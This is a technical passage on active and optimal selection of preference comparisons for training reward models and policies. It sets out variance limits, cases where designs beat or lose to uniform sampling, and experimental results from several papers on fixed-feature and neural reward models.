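In the linear calculation, the information in the chosen pairs cannot exceed LΣ, the total for the whole pool. The variance of an estimated reward difference is therefore at least zᵀ(LΣ)⁻¹z, the leverage of that pair. Uniform sampling without repeats collects nΣ on average. If n is large enough for the labels to cover every direction evenly, its variance is about L/n times the leverage. A design can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most about L/n, for every pair and for all the squared-error measures. At n = L, both methods label the whole pool, so their variances are equal.

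This limit has little effect when there are far fewer labels than candidate pairs. With 10,000 labels for a million pairs, the gain can be as high as 100. Shen and colleagues select between 125 and 1,000 pairs at a time from 20,000 candidates, so the limit for each batch is between 20 and 160. But if the developer can label half the pool, the gain is at most about 2.

In a Gaussian pool, labeling the longest pairs is best for average error, with length measured after the linear change of features. The table shows the factor by which this lowers the average variance compared with uniform sampling.

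| Share of the pool labelled | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The limit of L/n assumes that uniform sampling covers every direction, which fails if only one pair contains a direction. In the pool with one rare pair among 1,000, drawing 500 pairs without repeats misses the rare pair half the time. A design can always include that pair, but gets only one label for it. If the true reward difference is 1, the design ranks the pair correctly 73% of the time, compared with 62% for uniform sampling. If the design could label the pair repeatedly, it would almost never rank it incorrectly.

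### An informative pair that appears once

Theorem 2 of Scheid and colleagues shows how much being able to repeat labels matters. Prompts arrive one at a time, and the developer gets one comparison for each. The first n − 1 prompts each have two responses, with features (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The last prompt's responses have features (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true weight vector is either (0, 1) or (0, −1).

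In the first n − 1 comparisons, both responses have a reward of 0 and annotators choose between them at random, so only the final comparison gives information about θ*. The better response there has reward 1 and the other has reward −1, so the annotator chooses correctly with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The learner can do no better than follow that answer. When the answer is wrong, which happens 12% of the time, the learner loses 2 in reward, so the expected regret is 0.24 however large n is.

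No sampling rule, whether uniform, optimal or adaptive, can improve on this. The theorem gives a smaller constant, but it also applies to every rule. If the developer could return to the last prompt, the majority of 25 independent answers would be wrong only about once in a million times. The advantage of an optimal design in such a pool comes entirely from repeating the same question, which helps only if the new answers are independent of the old ones.

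### A shortcut that leaves out the common pairs

Choosing the best subset of n pairs is a hard combinatorial problem, and an approximate solution can do worse than uniform sampling. Shen and colleagues give every pair in the pool a weight of 1, compute the derivative of the information matrix's determinant with respect to each weight, and label the pairs with the largest derivatives. Each derivative equals the determinant times the pair's leverage (including the logistic factor), so the method labels the pairs with the highest leverage.

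Suppose 900 pairs are (1, 0) and 100 are (0, 1), with all rewards close to zero. The leverage is 1/900 for a common pair and 1/100 for a rare one. With a budget of 100, the shortcut labels all the rare pairs and none of the common ones, so the first weight remains unknown. Uniform sampling labels about 90 common pairs and 10 rare ones, which is enough to estimate both weights.

The shortcut fails because it scores each pair as if the rest of the pool already had labels. Shen and colleagues also mention drawing pairs at random in proportion to their derivatives, which splits the labels about evenly between the two directions here. Another of their variants adds the information from earlier batches to the matrix, which lowers a direction's score once it has many labels but does not help with the first batch.

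### A design that ignores the logistic curve

Uniform sampling can also beat an exactly optimal design if the design ignores how predictable the answers are. Suppose there is only one feature, its true weight is 1, and the pool contains one pair with z = 1 and one with z = 10. The design that maximises V(π) puts every label on the second pair, because its z² is 100 times as large. In the linear calculation, this design is about twice as good as uniform sampling.

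The information in one preference label is σ′(zθ*)z². With θ* = 1, this is 0.197 for z = 1 but only 0.0045 for z = 10, because σ′(10) is about 0.000045.

| Division of labels | Information per label |
|---|---|
| All on z = 10 (design based on V) | 0.0045 |
| Half on each (uniform sampling) | 0.1006 |
| All on z = 1 | 0.1966 |

The design gains about 1/22 as much information as uniform sampling. With 1,000 labels, uniform sampling estimates the weight with a standard error of 0.10. The design has a 96% chance of getting 1,000 identical answers, and then no finite weight maximizes the likelihood.

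As in the example of Das and colleagues, near-certain answers still reveal the sign of the weight, if not its size, so both methods have almost no simple regret here. With several features, the weights' relative sizes also matter for regret, because they determine which response is better when one is stronger on the first feature and weaker on the second.

### How much harm the logistic curve can do

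The example relies on a reward difference of 10, far outside the range that most of the theorems allow. Under the assumptions of Scheid and colleagues, reward differences are at most 2, so σ′ varies only between about 0.1 and 0.25. For large n, the design's worst-pair variance is then at most 9.5d/n, and no design can go below 4d/n. Ignoring the logistic curve therefore makes the worst-pair variance at most 2.4 times that of uniform sampling or any other design.

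With a single feature, choosing the longest pair does no harm as long as its reward difference, u, is below about 2.4. The information in a label is proportional to u²σ′(u), which increases up to that point, so the longest pair is also the most informative. When u is about 2.4, annotators choose the better response 92% of the time.

Whether 2 is a realistic limit on reward differences depends on the pool. With this limit, annotators choose the higher-reward response at most 88% of the time on average for any pair, which excludes pairs where one response is obviously bad. If differences can reach 4, the factor of 2.4 becomes 14. Any guarantee requires some limit, because Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of estimating the rewards is infinite if the rewards can be arbitrarily large.

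A developer who expects large reward differences can first fit a pilot estimate to a small uniform sample, then compute the optimal design with each zzᵀ weighted by the estimated σ′. In the example with z = 1 and z = 10, the weighted design chooses z = 1 whenever the pilot estimate is above 0.61. A pilot of 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.32, so it leads to the wrong choice roughly one time in nine. With 200 labels, this falls to about one time in 25.

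Updating the estimate after each batch, as Shen and colleagues do, can correct such mistakes. If the pilot estimate is too low, the design puts the next batch at z = 10. Those answers are more one-sided than the estimate predicts, so the estimate rises and the design goes back to z = 1.

The developer can also protect against a bad design without a pilot by using the design for half the labels and uniform sampling for the rest. Because information adds across labels, the mixture has at least half the information of either method in every direction. For large n, its variance is therefore at most twice that of the better method, whatever θ* is. In the example, the mixture gains 0.053 units of information per label, about half as much as uniform sampling and 12 times as much as the design.

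## Experiments on fixed features with a linear reward

Pools of real text lie somewhere between the even and lopsided pools above, and tests with fixed features and a linear reward give a rough idea of where. Mukherjee and colleagues ran four such tests, two on synthetic pools and two on real questions and responses.

### Four pools with simulated answers

Each entry in these pools is a list, made up of a question and K responses, and each unit of the budget n provides feedback on one whole list. The features are computed from embeddings, vectors that represent a text's content. Each feature is the product of one coordinate of the question's embedding and one coordinate of the response's, and all such pairs are used, so 6-dimensional embeddings produce 36 features. For the synthetic pools, the embeddings are random vectors scaled to unit length. For the real pools, Mukherjee and colleagues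 computed 768-dimensional embeddings with a model called Instructor and reduced them to 6 or 10 dimensions with a random projection.

The real text comes from two public datasets. Nectar has 183,000 questions with seven responses each, and Anthropic's preference dataset has 161,000 questions with two responses each. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted weights to the recorded preferences, treated these weights as the true θ*, and simulated new rankings instead of collecting them from annotators. The simulations used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists. They measured ranking loss, the number of wrongly ordered pairs per list, averaged over the pool and over 100 runs.

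The table gives the number of lists at which the design reached the lowest loss of its closest competitors.

| Pool | Lists | Responses per list | Features | Design | Closest baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, rankings | 400 | 4 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 150 | 500 |

The fourth test simulated annotators' numerical scores on a synthetic pool like the one in the first row. The design again had the lowest loss, and the loss for uniform sampling was slightly higher.

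Uniform sampling was among the closest baselines on the synthetic and Anthropic pools, so the design cut the labels needed relative to uniform sampling by factors of 1.7 and 3.3, respectively. On Nectar the closest baseline was APO, the adaptive rule of Das and colleagues. Uniform sampling did worse than APO there, so the reduction relative to uniform sampling should be at least 3.3, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not state a figure. The comparison with APO may also be uneven, because APO chooses single pairs and Mukherjee and colleagues split each list of five responses into its ten pairs to apply it. If each query to APO returned one comparison while each query to the design returned a ranking of five responses, 500 queries to APO gave less feedback than 500 lists would have.

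These factors look smaller when expressed as loss at the same budget. A model tends to misorder a pair only if the true difference is within a few standard errors. When small differences are common, the share of misordered pairs is therefore proportional to the standard error, which falls as 1/√n. A 3.3-fold saving in labels then corresponds to a loss about 45% lower at equal n, and a 1.7-fold saving to a loss about 23% lower.

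### How uneven the test pools are

Mukherjee and colleagues report neither the coherence μ nor λ_min for their pools, but their recipe for the synthetic pools gives enough detail to work out μ for those. For lists, zᵀV⁻¹z becomes a sum over the vectors in the list, and its maximum is still at least d.

In the test with scores, the random embeddings are spread evenly over all directions, so in a large pool V under uniform sampling is a multiple of the identity matrix. Since every list contains four vectors of length 1, all lists have the same leverage and μ equals 1. Uniform sampling is then optimal, apart from some chance unevenness among 400 lists. This is consistent with uniform sampling finishing a close second in the test.

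With rankings, the relevant vectors are differences between responses. If a₁ to a₄ are the embeddings of the four responses, the squared lengths of the six differences add up to

16 − ‖a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄‖².

This is 12 on average and at most 16, so μ is at most 4/3 in a large pool. The observed saving of 1.7 exceeds this limit from the linear calculation. One possible reason is the logistic factor. The true weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, and if they are uniform, the weight vector has length about 3.5, so some answers are much more predictable than others. Another possible reason is that the formulas apply to large n, whereas these runs fit 36 weights to 60–100 rankings.

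The real pools are probably less even. Multiplying two embeddings makes unusually long vectors more common, because a long question vector is sometimes multiplied by a long response difference. If both were independent Gaussian vectors with 6 entries each, a pool of 2,000 pairs would typically have a coherence of about 7, whereas the earlier formula for ordinary Gaussian features gives an upper limit of about 2.3.

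The saving by a factor of 3.3 on the Anthropic pool is consistent with a moderately uneven pool of this kind. Ranking loss is an average over the pool, so if μ limits the gain in ranking loss as it does for average squared error, μ on the Anthropic pool is probably at least 3. μ could be as high as L/d = 56. The gain is far below 56 and even further below the factor of 500 in the pool with one rare pair among a thousand.

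### What the simulation leaves out

The answers come from the fitted model, so the reward is exactly linear and the Plackett–Luce model holds exactly. This favours the optimal design, which can have a higher average error than uniform sampling when the reward is slightly nonlinear. Ranking loss also counts disagreements with the fitted weights, so it does not measure how well either method predicts the preferences of the people who made the original choices.

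The simulation also draws a new, independent answer each time the design repeats a list. If each pair had only one recorded choice, the L/n limit would apply, and the design could reduce squared error by a factor of at most about 2 compared with 1,000 uniform labels from the pool of 2,000.

The gain from optimal design also depends partly on how many dimensions the experimenter keeps when projecting the embeddings, and Mukherjee and colleagues report only one choice for each dataset. Without the projection, multiplying embeddings of length 768 would give 589,824 features for 2,000 pairs. Almost every pair would then have its own direction and a leverage of 1, so uniform sampling would be optimal by the worst-pair criterion, and labels on some pairs would help little in predicting the others. Shrinking the embeddings makes the pairs overlap enough for a linear model to generalise.

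### The cost of ignoring the logistic curve

The design in these tests is based on V(π), which leaves out the logistic curve. To measure how much this omission hurts performance, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the synthetic ranking test with two responses per list and 500 labels. They compared the V(π) design with the best design for a developer who already knows θ*. They also tried a plug-in rule, which uses the V(π) design for a pilot sample of m labels and then switches to a design based on the pilot estimate.

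| Rule | Largest squared error | Share of pairs misordered |
|---|---|---|
| Design based on V | 15.8 | 10.7% |
| Plug-in, switching after 400 labels | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| Plug-in, switching after 300 | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Plug-in, switching after 200 | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Plug-in, switching after 100 | 100.4 | 14.2% |
| Design that knows θ* | 9.2 | 9.2% |

Ignoring the logistic curve raises the worst squared error by a factor of 1.7 but the share of misordered pairs by only 1.5 percentage points. A squared error of 15.8 means that the model's estimate of some reward difference is off by about 4, yet the model orders 89% of the pairs correctly.

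The plug-in rule does surprisingly badly on the worst pair. Information adds across labels, so for large n a rule that switches after m of 500 labels should have a variance at most 500/m times that of the ordinary design. For m = 400, 300, 200 and 100, these limits are 1.25, 1.7, 2.5 and 5. The observed ratios are 1.25, 1.9, 4.2 and 6.4, so the labels collected after the switch were of almost no use for the worst pair. The probable cause is a poor first estimate, since 100 yes-or-no answers determine 36 weights only loosely. This weakens the case for a small pilot sample when there are many features, although the result does not cover rules that keep updating their estimate after each batch.

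### A design for getting every sign right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (later revised under the title *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*), instead want the fitted model to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool, with probability at least 1 − δ. This depends only on the sign of each reward difference, not its size.

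A pair's sign is safe once the standard error of its reward difference is small compared with the difference itself. The number of labels needed therefore depends on

ρ* = min over π of maxₗ zₗᵀH(π)⁻¹zₗ / (zₗᵀθ*)²,

where H(π) = Σₗ π(l) σ′(zₗᵀθ*) zₗzₗᵀ is the information per label. Without the denominator, this would be a G-optimal design that takes the logistic curve into account. Dividing by the squared difference moves labels towards near-ties.

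Their algorithm starts with a G-optimal warm-up and then works in rounds. Each round computes a design for the pairs whose signs are still in doubt, buys labels, and drops the pairs whose estimated differences exceed a threshold that halves every round. At the end, the algorithm buys a fresh set of answers to the questions it asked in the rounds, because the confidence bound in the proof does not apply to pairs chosen in response to earlier answers. Let Δ be the smallest true reward difference in absolute value and ℓ = ⌈log(4/Δ)⌉. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm needs at most

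C · [ℓ(ρ* + ρ₀) + κdγ] · log(2ℓ²L(L + 2)/δ)

labels, plus a rounding term of order ℓd². Here C is an unspecified constant, γ is 64(d log 6 + log((L + 2)/δ)), and ρ₀ is 3γ times the smallest attainable value of maxₗ zₗᵀH(π)⁻¹zₗ.

The revised paper also proves that any method with the same guarantee needs on average at least

(8/κ) · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ))

labels. The argument takes the pair that is hardest to settle and finds a small change in θ* that reverses its sign. Unless there are enough labels to detect this change, the method cannot tell which response is better.

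Both bounds grow in proportion to ρ*, so the dependence on ρ* is unavoidable. But the other terms in the upper bound are very large. For 2,000 pairs, 36 features and δ = 0.05, the warm-up formula gives more than 35 million labels, even if the two answers to every comparison are equally likely. Like the regret bound of Scheid and colleagues, this guarantee is uninformative for budgets of ordinary size.

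### When the two targets disagree

Zhao and Jun illustrate the difference with d pairs at right angles to each other. The reward difference is ε for one pair and 1 for the others. Uniform sampling is G-optimal on this pool. Ignoring logarithms, a rule that labels the pair with the widest confidence interval needs order d/ε² labels to get every sign right, while their rule needs order d + 1/ε². The table gives this example's values for d = 36 and ε = 0.1, using the large-n formula and multiplying the variances by n.

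| | Uniform sampling | Design for signs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, pairs with difference 1 | 183 | 579 |
| Variance, pair with difference 0.1 | 144 | 5.8 |
| Largest variance divided by squared difference | 14,400 | 579 |

The design for signs needs 1/25 as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same certainty about every sign. The pool's coherence μ is 1, so coherence does not limit this kind of gain. But the design's worst-pair variance is 3.2 times that of uniform sampling, because it gives 69% of the labels to the near-tie.

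Whether that is a good use of labels depends on what the reward model is for. Zhao and Jun object to simple regret because it ignores mistakes among responses below the best one, which can matter in training. But getting the sign of the near-tie wrong loses only 0.1 in reward. A developer who wants accurate reward differences, or only needs to avoid bad choices, has little reason to use so many labels to determine that sign.

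### Tests on recorded human choices

In their experiments, Zhao and Jun replace the round-based algorithm with a simpler rule. For each pair, they subtract the absolute estimated difference from the width of the confidence interval, then label the pair with the largest result. They test this rule on Anthropic's dataset with fixed embeddings from Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. The first version of the paper also used two other preference datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback.

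Unlike the simulated tests, these tests use the recorded choices as labels, so the reward may not be linear and each pair has only one independent answer. The rules select 50 pairs at a time. The results are accuracies averaged over 50 random splits into training and test pairs, where accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model predicts the recorded choice.

On Anthropic's data, Zhao and Jun find that their rule is consistently more accurate than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other baselines. D-optimal design does well early but improves little towards the end. Uncertainty sampling, which labels the pair with the smallest estimated difference, improves slowly at first but nearly matches their rule by the end. Zhao and Jun do not report how many labels random selection needs to match their rule or D-optimal design, so these results cannot be compared with the factors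 of 1.7 and 3.3. Like Mukherjee and colleagues, they report neither μ nor λ_min for their pools.

The version of D-optimal design in this test adds whichever pair most increases the determinant of the information matrix I. Since

det(I + σ′zzᵀ) = det(I) · (1 + σ′zᵀI⁻¹z),

this is the pair with the largest σ′zᵀI⁻¹z, and the rule differs from APO only by the factor σ′. Zhao and Jun also point to work by Kveton and colleagues (2025), who use an equivalent rule without determinants for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

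Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design stalls because it doesn't use the answers, but their formula for it evaluates σ′ at the fitted weights, which depend on the answers. Two effects described earlier could also explain the stall. A design can have higher average error when the reward is not quite linear, and any selection rule that can label each pair only once has a shrinking advantage.

### Choosing the best of eight responses

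Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, so the revised paper adds a test closer to simple regret. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes eight responses, and the fitted reward model picks one. Two larger reward models then score the choice. Zhao and Jun measure each method's gain over picking a response at random and report the percentage by which their rule's gain exceeds the baseline's.

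The proposed rule does better than all five baselines under both judges at three labelling budgets. Its advantage over D-optimal design is among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals include zero. The judges are models trained on preferences, so their scores are only a proxy for what people would choose.

A final test uses 100 synthetic pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs have large reward differences. The other forty are short vectors that share one direction apart from θ*, with reward differences between about 0.045 and 0.09. Zhao and Jun count the pairs whose estimated difference exceeds its estimated uncertainty after 10,048 and 20,000 labels. A practical version of their round-based algorithm, with a warm-up of only 75 labels, does best at both label counts. The test favours this algorithm because it is designed to satisfy the same criterion and the pool has many near-ties.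 Uncertainty sampling does much worse than random selection because it concentrates its labels on the forty difficult pairs and leaves most other directions poorly measured.

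## Experiments that train neural reward models and policies

When a developer trains a whole neural network on the labels, the features can change as labels arrive. If the labels are used to train a policy, the developer cares more about the policy's responses than about the error of any reward difference. Four papers compare active with random selection under these conditions. They took their labels from recorded human choices, other reward models or large language models acting as judges, rather than collecting new ones from people. The papers disagree about whether active selection helps, but they test different rules, and only one tests a D-optimal rule.

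### A large saving on film reviews

Das and colleagues report the most favourable result. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews and built 5,000 pairs of texts, counting the text that a sentiment classifier rated more positive as the better one. A reward model fitted to 250 pairs (5%) chosen by their rule was more accurate on held-out pairs than one fitted to 2,000 pairs (40%) chosen at random.

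They then trained two policies with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One used a reward model fitted to 500 selected pairs, and the other used the best reward model from random selection, which was fitted to 2,000 pairs. The first policy won 60% of the comparisons between them when the classifier's ratings were used as the true reward.

The rule in these experiments is simpler than the adaptive rule in the paper's theorem. Each batch consists of the pairs with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, where z is a pair's feature vector and V is the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs labelled so far plus a small multiple of the identity. This is a greedy uncertainty rule, not an optimal design, because it doesn't solve for the proportions π. It also doesn't use the answers to earlier comparisons. V starts as a multiple of the identity, so the first batch contains the pairs with the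 longest feature vectors. Because V changes only between batches, a batch can fill up with near-copies of one pair.

The eightfold saving is not an estimate of coherence, because the variance formulas do not apply here. Even the small GPT-2 has 768 features, so 250 labels leave most of the weights undetermined. The labels were also unusually clean, because the classifier always picks the text it rates higher, while Bradley–Terry annotators would often pick the other one when the two ratings are close.

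The second experiment used Google's gemma-2b on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's preference dataset. A reward model based on Mistral-7B supplied the ground truth. Das and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much higher this reward model scored the chosen response than the rejected one, then assembled a training set of 8,000 pairs.

| Reward difference | Pairs available | Pairs in the training set |
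|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | about 7,500 (43%) | 4,500 (56%) |
| 1 to 3 | about 6,500 (38%) | 2,500 (31%) |
| Above 3 | about 3,300 (19%) | 1,000 (13%) |

They chose this mixture because it makes random selection more likely to waste labels on near-ties. The shift is moderate but favours their method. The three groups also exclude pairs on which the reward model contradicted the recorded choice by more than 1, so the training set omits the most doubtful labels.

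With 2,000 labels collected over 20 rounds, the policy based on selected pairs again won 60:40, this time on 2,000 test prompts scored by the same Mistral-based model. The sampling error over that many prompts is about one percentage point, not counting differences between training runs. Das and colleagues do not say how many runs they did.

### A D-optimal rule on a retrained last layer

Shen and colleagues tested a D-optimal rule with features that changed between batches of labels. Their reward model is a small network with three hidden layers that takes a response's embedding from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or LLaMA3-8B as input. The 64 units of the last hidden layer serve as the features φ. After every batch of labels, they retrained the whole network, so the next selection used new features as well as new weights.

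Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting comparisons, including random selection, on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, with five seeds each. In each round they drew 500 prompts at random, paired up the ten available responses to each prompt, and kept 20,000 random pairs as candidates. Each rule then selected 125 to 1,000 of these pairs. Public reward models acted as annotators.

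The experiments measured the rank correlation between fitted and true rewards across 500 responses to each test prompt. They also measured the true reward of the response that the fitted model ranked first among the 500, which amounts to simple regret averaged over prompts.

The D-optimal rule and its variant that counts information from earlier batches did better than the other six rules, and their results varied less between seeds. Shen and colleagues show this as curves and do not state how many labels the rules saved. They maximise the determinant only approximately, so the chosen batches are not exactly optimal.

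One of the losing rules maximised the determinant of V, which ignores the logistic curve. It differs from the D-optimal rule only in leaving out the factor p(1 − p), so estimating how predictable each answer is must have helped. This matters for the theory because the designs with proved upper bounds are based on V. In the fixed-feature test by Mukherjee and colleagues, ignoring the logistic curve raised the share of misordered pairs by only 1.5 percentage points. The effect is probably larger here because training on preferences pushes good and bad responses apart in the last layer. The pairs with the longest feature vectors then tend to have near-certain answers, and a rule based on V would choose those pairs first.

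Shen and colleagues also changed the pool of comparisons by letting annotators compare responses to different prompts. Most results improved under every selection rule, and the rule that picks the comparisons closest to a tie gained the most. Random selection improved without any design, much as it does when a developer replaces a poorly connected set of comparisons with a better connected one.

### One comparison for each prompt

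*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selected which responses to compare, rather than which prompts. For each of about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters wrote one response each. A selection rule picked one of the 435 possible pairs, and the language model Qwen3-235B scored both responses to decide the winner. The baseline picked a pair at random. Every prompt got one comparison, so no rule could shift comparisons from common kinds of prompt to rare ones.

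The rules measured uncertainty as the spread of predictions across an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen reward model. Melikidze and colleagues then used each finished dataset to train two new 8-billion-parameter models. One was a reward model, which they tested on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The other was a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which they tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat quality.

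The table gives improvements over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge scores responses from 1 to 5, and the score gap is the difference between its average scores for the winning and losing responses.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Score gap | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
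| Double Thompson sampling | Two plausible best responses | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | A plausible best and a plausible worst response | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that is still plausible | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

None of these rules is an optimal design. InfoMax, a greedy uncertainty rule, is the most similar to the one that Das and colleagues used. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, InfoMax produced a worse policy than random selection and a reward model of about the same quality.

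InfoMax selects the pair of responses with the widest confidence interval on the probability that one beats the other. For a given uncertainty about the reward difference, that interval is widest when the probability is near one half, so InfoMax tends to select closely matched pairs. It also favoured small, older models because their quality is hard to predict. The winning responses in its pairs scored 3.7 on average, compared with 4.5 under random selection.

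Melikidze and colleagues introduced DRTS and DeltaUCB, which look for comparisons with large differences in quality. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, these methods produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000, a 6- to 12-fold reduction in labels. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the results from the full dataset.

Even the smaller saving is uncertain. When Melikidze and colleagues reran the two rules with five seeds, the reward models improved by 0.277 and 0.282 on average, about the same as the 0.278 in the table for random selection. The figures in the main comparison were higher, possibly because they tuned the active rules' settings separately for reward models and for policies. The policy gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101, each with a standard deviation of 0.006.

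Random selection also did much better with two other training algorithms, IPO and SimPO, but only with large datasets. Its disadvantage in the table therefore depends partly on the use of DPO.

### Comparing a policy's own responses

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied online DPO, in which the policy being trained writes the candidate responses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for 625 steps with batches of 64 pairs, using three seeds. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5 family. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

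The active rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over many different texts. From these prompts, it then selects for labeling the pairs with the largest margin in implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made a response. The random baseline draws pairs uniformly from the same kind of candidates.

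Oh and colleagues call the rule uncertainty-based, but its second step selects the pairs on which the policy already has the strongest preference. The rule does not measure how well the labels determine the reward, and it is not an optimal design.

Their tables cover 27 combinations of model, task and judge. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, and active selection in 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. However, random selection had the higher average in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge.

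| Model and task | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

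Two of the active win rates are below 50%, so the judge slightly preferred the starting model to the trained one.

Win rates can be misleading when the judge is weak. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver safety reward model, by step 500 the policy gave empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

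Active selection sometimes seemed to prevent this kind of collapse. On harmlessness with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points on average under random selection and did not fall under active selection. But the standard deviation under random selection was 15.9 points across three seeds. One run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed would produce these figures, so the apparent benefit may come from a single failed run. On the instruction data with Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa, accuracy instead fell by 9.4 points on average under active selection and rose by 1.1 under random selection.

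Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra time is hard to justify. It is spent generating candidates and computing entropies and margins, so it is little guide to how long a design computed from stored features would take. Shen and colleagues describe their D-optimal selection as fast enough to run in real time.

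### Different rules and different goals

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their different rules for selecting comparisons. Shen and colleagues varied only this rule and found that selecting for the largest predicted difference and selecting for the smallest both did worse than D-optimal selection. Oh and colleagues used the largest predicted difference as their second step, so their negative result is compatible with a gain from D-optimal design. They list testing only one active rule as a limitation of their study.

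InfoMax also differs from a D-optimal rule in that it scores each prompt without regard to the other pairs in the batch, so it can select 64 pairs that test the same uncertain direction before the ensemble is updated. A rule that maximises the determinant of the whole batch's information matrix would spread those labels across directions. Shen and colleagues' shortcut also scores pairs one by one, but it gives a pair a lower score if many other candidates resemble it.

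The best choice of comparisons also depends on how the labels will be used. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which both had score gaps above 2.5, produced much better policies than random selection, InfoMax or double Thompson sampling. A design meant to estimate rewards precisely would tend to avoid such lopsided comparisons, because their answers are nearly certain. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps help DPO by giving a clearer and less noisy training signal. The quality of a policy trained with DPO is therefore a poor test of whether a design reduces reward error. The experiment's reward models are a better test, and they showed little difference between InfoMax and random selection.

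### Well-spread candidates and average scores

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because the policy's own responses already form a varied and informative pool. Their explanation agrees with the theory but remains a conjecture, because they did not vary the pool and none of the four papers reports coherence.

Melikidze and colleagues varied the pool of models that supplied responses, but only for DRTS. The policy was much worse with responses from only the 15 largest models than with responses from all 30, but it was nearly as good with responses from five of the largest and five of the smallest. This shows that DRTS needs responses of different quality. They did not run the same test for random selection, so we can't tell how the pool affects the gap between the two methods.

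The papers' candidate pools can also leave out rare directions, and a design can only select pairs that are in the pool. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is of a rare but important kind. If a developer draws 500 prompts at random in each round, as Shen and colleagues do, such a prompt appears in only about 5% of rounds.

All four papers measure averages: accuracy over test pairs, rank correlation, benchmark scores or win rates. A G-optimal design can greatly reduce the worst-pair variance and leave the average unchanged, as in the earlier example with 1% rare pairs, so these experiments could miss its main benefit. Averaging does not explain why the papers disagree, though, since Shen and colleagues found a gain on average measures too.

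### Features that change after selection

A design is optimal only for the features used to compute it. Retraining the network changes those features, so two responses that were far apart may move close together, and a label comparing them that looked informative may add little. The mismatch is larger in the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, who selected pairs using one model's features and then trained a different model.

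No paper isolates this effect by comparing selection on old and new features. The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, whose D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Fresher features, better estimates of p, or less duplication within a batch could each explain this. Das and colleagues saw higher accuracy with 20 rounds than with 5 at the same number of labels, but their reward model also trained for ten more passes after every round, which may account for the difference.

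Shen and colleagues conjecture that their method works because the embeddings are already close to features in which the reward is linear. If so, retraining would change the useful directions only slightly. They did not test this by measuring how far the features moved or by using poorer embeddings.

### Label noise and pretrained models

The theory assumes Bradley–Terry noise, but a judge's errors may not follow that model. The judge used by Melikidze and colleagues agreed with UltraFeedback's recorded preferences on 77% of pairs. If its errors fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, a rule that favours such pairs will collect the least reliable labels, which could explain why InfoMax did badly for policies. This explanation would also fit the large saving on IMDb, where the labels followed the true reward exactly. Neither paper varied the noise while keeping the selection rule and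 the pool fixed.

Oh and colleagues come closest to such a test by using judges of very different quality. Random selection did at least as well with GPT-5 judges as with the weaker ones, so poor labels alone cannot explain why their active rule failed. But the same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so changing the judge also changed how the results were measured.

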